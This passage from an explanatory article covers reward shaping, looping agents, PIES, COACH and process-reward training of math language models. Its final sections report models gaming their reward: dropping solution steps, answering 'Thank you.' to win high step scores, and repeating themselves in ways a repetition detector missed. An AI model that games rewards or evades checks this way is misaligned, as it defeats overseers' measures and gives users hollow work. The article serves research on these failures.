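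In a grid of four cells, an expert rewarded agents for moving away from the goal. The agent using the original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration, but the corrected agent did. When the expert gave good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one that received no advice. Praise makes Φ more and more negative, so the value the agent adds back outweighs the encouragement it received earlier.

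Suppose the corridor trainer's rewards are the only ones, and the potentials have settled for an agent that paces. Without the correction, the agent values stepping back at 24.6 and finishing at 1, as it did before the conversion. With the correction, it adds −24.6 and −1 to these values, so both become zero. The trainer's rewards therefore either bring the loop back or have no effect. The agent in the large grid may have escaped its loop only because Φ hadn't settled within 100 episodes.

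Behboudian and colleagues propose a different method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns one value function from the task reward and another from the advice, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. In their tests, the agent found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the 2015 guarantee only as "claimed" and presents PIES as the alternative.

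PIES keeps the advice from distorting the agent's final policy, but not its behavior while the advice still has weight. Suppose the corridor has a task reward of +1 at the goal. Once both value functions have converged, the advice value of pacing is 23.6 higher than that of finishing, while reaching the goal two moves later lowers the task value by only 0.02. The agent therefore prefers pacing until the weight on the advice falls below about 0.001, so the advice delays learning instead of speeding it up.

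The designer also has to choose how fast the weight falls. Behboudian and colleagues knew how good the advice was and set the speed to match, lowering the weight over five episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice in the small grid. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a fixed schedule can waste effort on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

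### Treating a key press as a comment

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the dogs that treated feedback as a signal got home more often than the ones that maximized reward, because they didn't add up their feedback. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm of this kind, which uses feedback as direct labels on the agent's policy.

Suppose such a learner assumes that the trainer presses the correct key 80% of the time and that only one of the two moves in each cell is right. One reward for stepping forward makes the odds 4 to 1 that forward is right in that cell. After ten rewards, the odds are about a million to one. With every lap that ends in a reward, the learner becomes more confident that it should go forward, whereas a reward-maximizing agent learns that looping still produces reward.

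Like an agent with γ = 0, such a learner can't choose between two directions if the trainer praises both.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, formalizes the comparison with usual behavior that Deep COACH also relies on. It assumes that the trainer reports the advantage of an action,

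A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the return from behaving as usual from the start. A positive advantage means that the action was an improvement.

If the agent already follows the best policy, V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a) available in that state, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage. The idealized corridor trainer would give these same scores after subtracting the best available rating in each place. Since none of the scores is positive, no loop can have a positive total.

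While the agent is still learning, some advantages are positive, but they don't give it a new incentive to loop. If r is the reward in the task the trainer has in mind, then on average A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the task reward plus a potential-based term with V as the potential. Advantages measured against one fixed policy therefore rank all policies in the same order as the trainer's task does. They include the task reward, which was missing when the designer turned key presses into potentials.

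*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that the expected advantage of every later step is zero as long as the agent follows its current policy. Adding later advantages to the first one therefore doesn't change the total on average, so a long horizon and a short one give the same expected estimate.

This assumes that people give advantages as feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the learner's past behavior by having Mechanical Turk workers watch a virtual dog walk to a goal three times. On the third walk, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. The first two walks had been worse, the same or better, depending on the group. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of the third walk was +9.8 when the dog had improved, −18.3 when it had stayed the same and −10.8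 when it had gotten worse.

The same step therefore earned praise or punishment depending on what came before. But an action that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, and trainers punished it when the dog's behavior did not change. Ho and colleagues' trainers deviated in the other direction and kept rewarding correct steps after a week of perfect walks. Human feedback depends on the learner's progress but does not equal the advantage, so an agent that maximizes its sum can still find loops.

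The simplest form of COACH avoids positive reward circuits because it doesn't add up rewards over time. Each time the trainer gives feedback, COACH makes the action just taken more or less likely, in proportion to the feedback, and never estimates a future return. MacGlashan and colleagues compared it with two other learners in an 8-by-5 grid, using simulated trainers and 99 runs for each combination of learner and trainer.

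| Simulated feedback | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | TAMER, γ = 0 | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only +5 at the goal and −1 for forbidden cells | learned fastest | could fail to learn | did poorly |
| The same, plus +1 for every correct move | fell into positive circuits | did best | did slightly worse than TAMER |
| Advantage over current behavior | mostly floundered, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | never improved in 29% of runs | did best |

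With the second kind of feedback, which resembles what most human trainers give, an agent next to the goal could step away and back forever, which was worth 49.7 to Q-learning, while reaching the goal was worth 5. The third kind should be safe to add up according to the formula for A, but Q-learning mostly failed with it, probably because the formula requires a fixed policy. The learner's policy kept changing, so its estimates mixed advantages measured against different policies.

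COACH did poorly with the first kind of feedback because a reward at the goal changed only the last action. Its designers added an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent decisions that lets each press also change earlier ones, with a weight multiplied by λ for each step back. With λ = 0.9, COACH learned reasonable behavior from this feedback.

A trace can bring the loop back, though, because it also counts a press toward earlier moves. A step back then gets credit for the praise that follows it, in the same proportions as if the agent discounted future rewards with γ = λ. In the corridor, looping should become attractive again when λ is above about 0.82. The comparison doesn't test this, because the simulated learner that did well with praise for every step used λ = 0.

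On a real robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, the trainer used λ = 0.95 for ordinary presses and 0.9999 for a strong reward of +4, which correspond to horizons of about 0.7 seconds and 5.5 minutes. The robot learned all five behaviors in under two minutes each, including going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, where looping was the goal. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used the strong reward to reinforce a whole sequence of actions. An untrained person who used it for every good step would risk creating a loop.

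### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

Developers who train language models to solve math problems can likewise reward a correct final answer or use a process reward model, which scores every step of the written solution. If they add up the step scores, the model can raise its total by adding steps with positive scores or leaving out steps with negative scores.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second effect. A model wrote three steps that planned its approach and six that carried it out, some of them wrong. At γ = 1, the scores for all nine steps added up to 2.54, while the first three alone added up to 2.71. The model would have scored higher by stopping after the plan, and training on the sum taught it to think about problems without solving them.

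Cheng and colleagues replace the sum of step scores with the minimum. The return at each step is the lowest score still to come, and steps after the worst one get zero. They got the idea from how developers already choose among finished answers, ranking each by its worst step. In practice, they multiply every score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, so that ordinary training code can still add up the results.

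An extra step can never raise the lowest reward, so the agent gains nothing by looping. In the corridor, the lowest reward is +1 for walking straight to the goal and −0.5 for pacing. The agent finishes at every γ, even if the trainer ignores steps back instead of punishing them.

Maximizing the lowest reward ignores most of the trainer's feedback. If a trainer gives +0.5 for any step along the path and +1 for the house, the lowest reward is 0.5 whether the dog paces or goes home, so the larger reward for arriving has no effect. A single mistake by the trainer also matters more. If the trainer presses a key late and gives −0.2 to a move that every route requires, the dog does better by pushing against a wall that has no score than by reaching the goal.

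Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, using about 8,000 training problems. The table shows its average score on five sets of test problems.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores | about 30 after 80 training steps |
| Minimum of step scores | 48.3 |
| Correct final answers | 48.3 |
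| Minimum of step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum collapsed after 25 steps. Training on the minimum did as well as checking final answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one test set in about 30% as many steps. (The paper gives 49.3 for the minimum, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.) The advantage of the last row is less certain, because 4.5 of its 5 points come from a single test set, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. On two other models, adding some correct answers raised the average by two and three points.

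The minimum delayed cheating but didn't prevent it. After about 270 steps, the model trained only on step scores began to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you." or with nothing at all. The scorer rates each step without information about whether more steps will follow, so it gave these replies high scores, and the reward rose while the number of correct answers fell. This happened in every experiment that used step scores alone. If the route to the goal contains one punished move, a trainer's agent could fail in the same way by jumping into a pit that has no score yet. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and this check is again an added task reward.

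Cheng and colleagues also ran into the problem with subtracting an average. They compared each step's score with the average step score of the model's other answers, which penalized answers with many steps more than answers with few. The model learned to write a single, very long step, just as an agent in an episodic task learns to end early when every move has a negative reward.

These results apply only partly to live human reward. Both kinds of agent add up judgments of single steps and receive no reward after the attempt ends, so its length affects the total. But a language model's state includes everything it has written so far, so it never returns to an earlier state and can't complete a positive circuit in the strict sense. Its scorer is also a fixed program trained on human judgments of whether steps are correct, so it doesn't encourage beginners or lose interest as a trainer might.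 The models trained on the sum of step scores failed by leaving out steps rather than repeating them.

Repetition did cause one collapse, in a run that doubled the step scores and also rewarded correct answers. Long, highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and the model's accuracy fell sharply within five updates. At least part of the reward for these solutions came from the check, which covers only the final answer. Withholding that reward from repetitive solutions hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.
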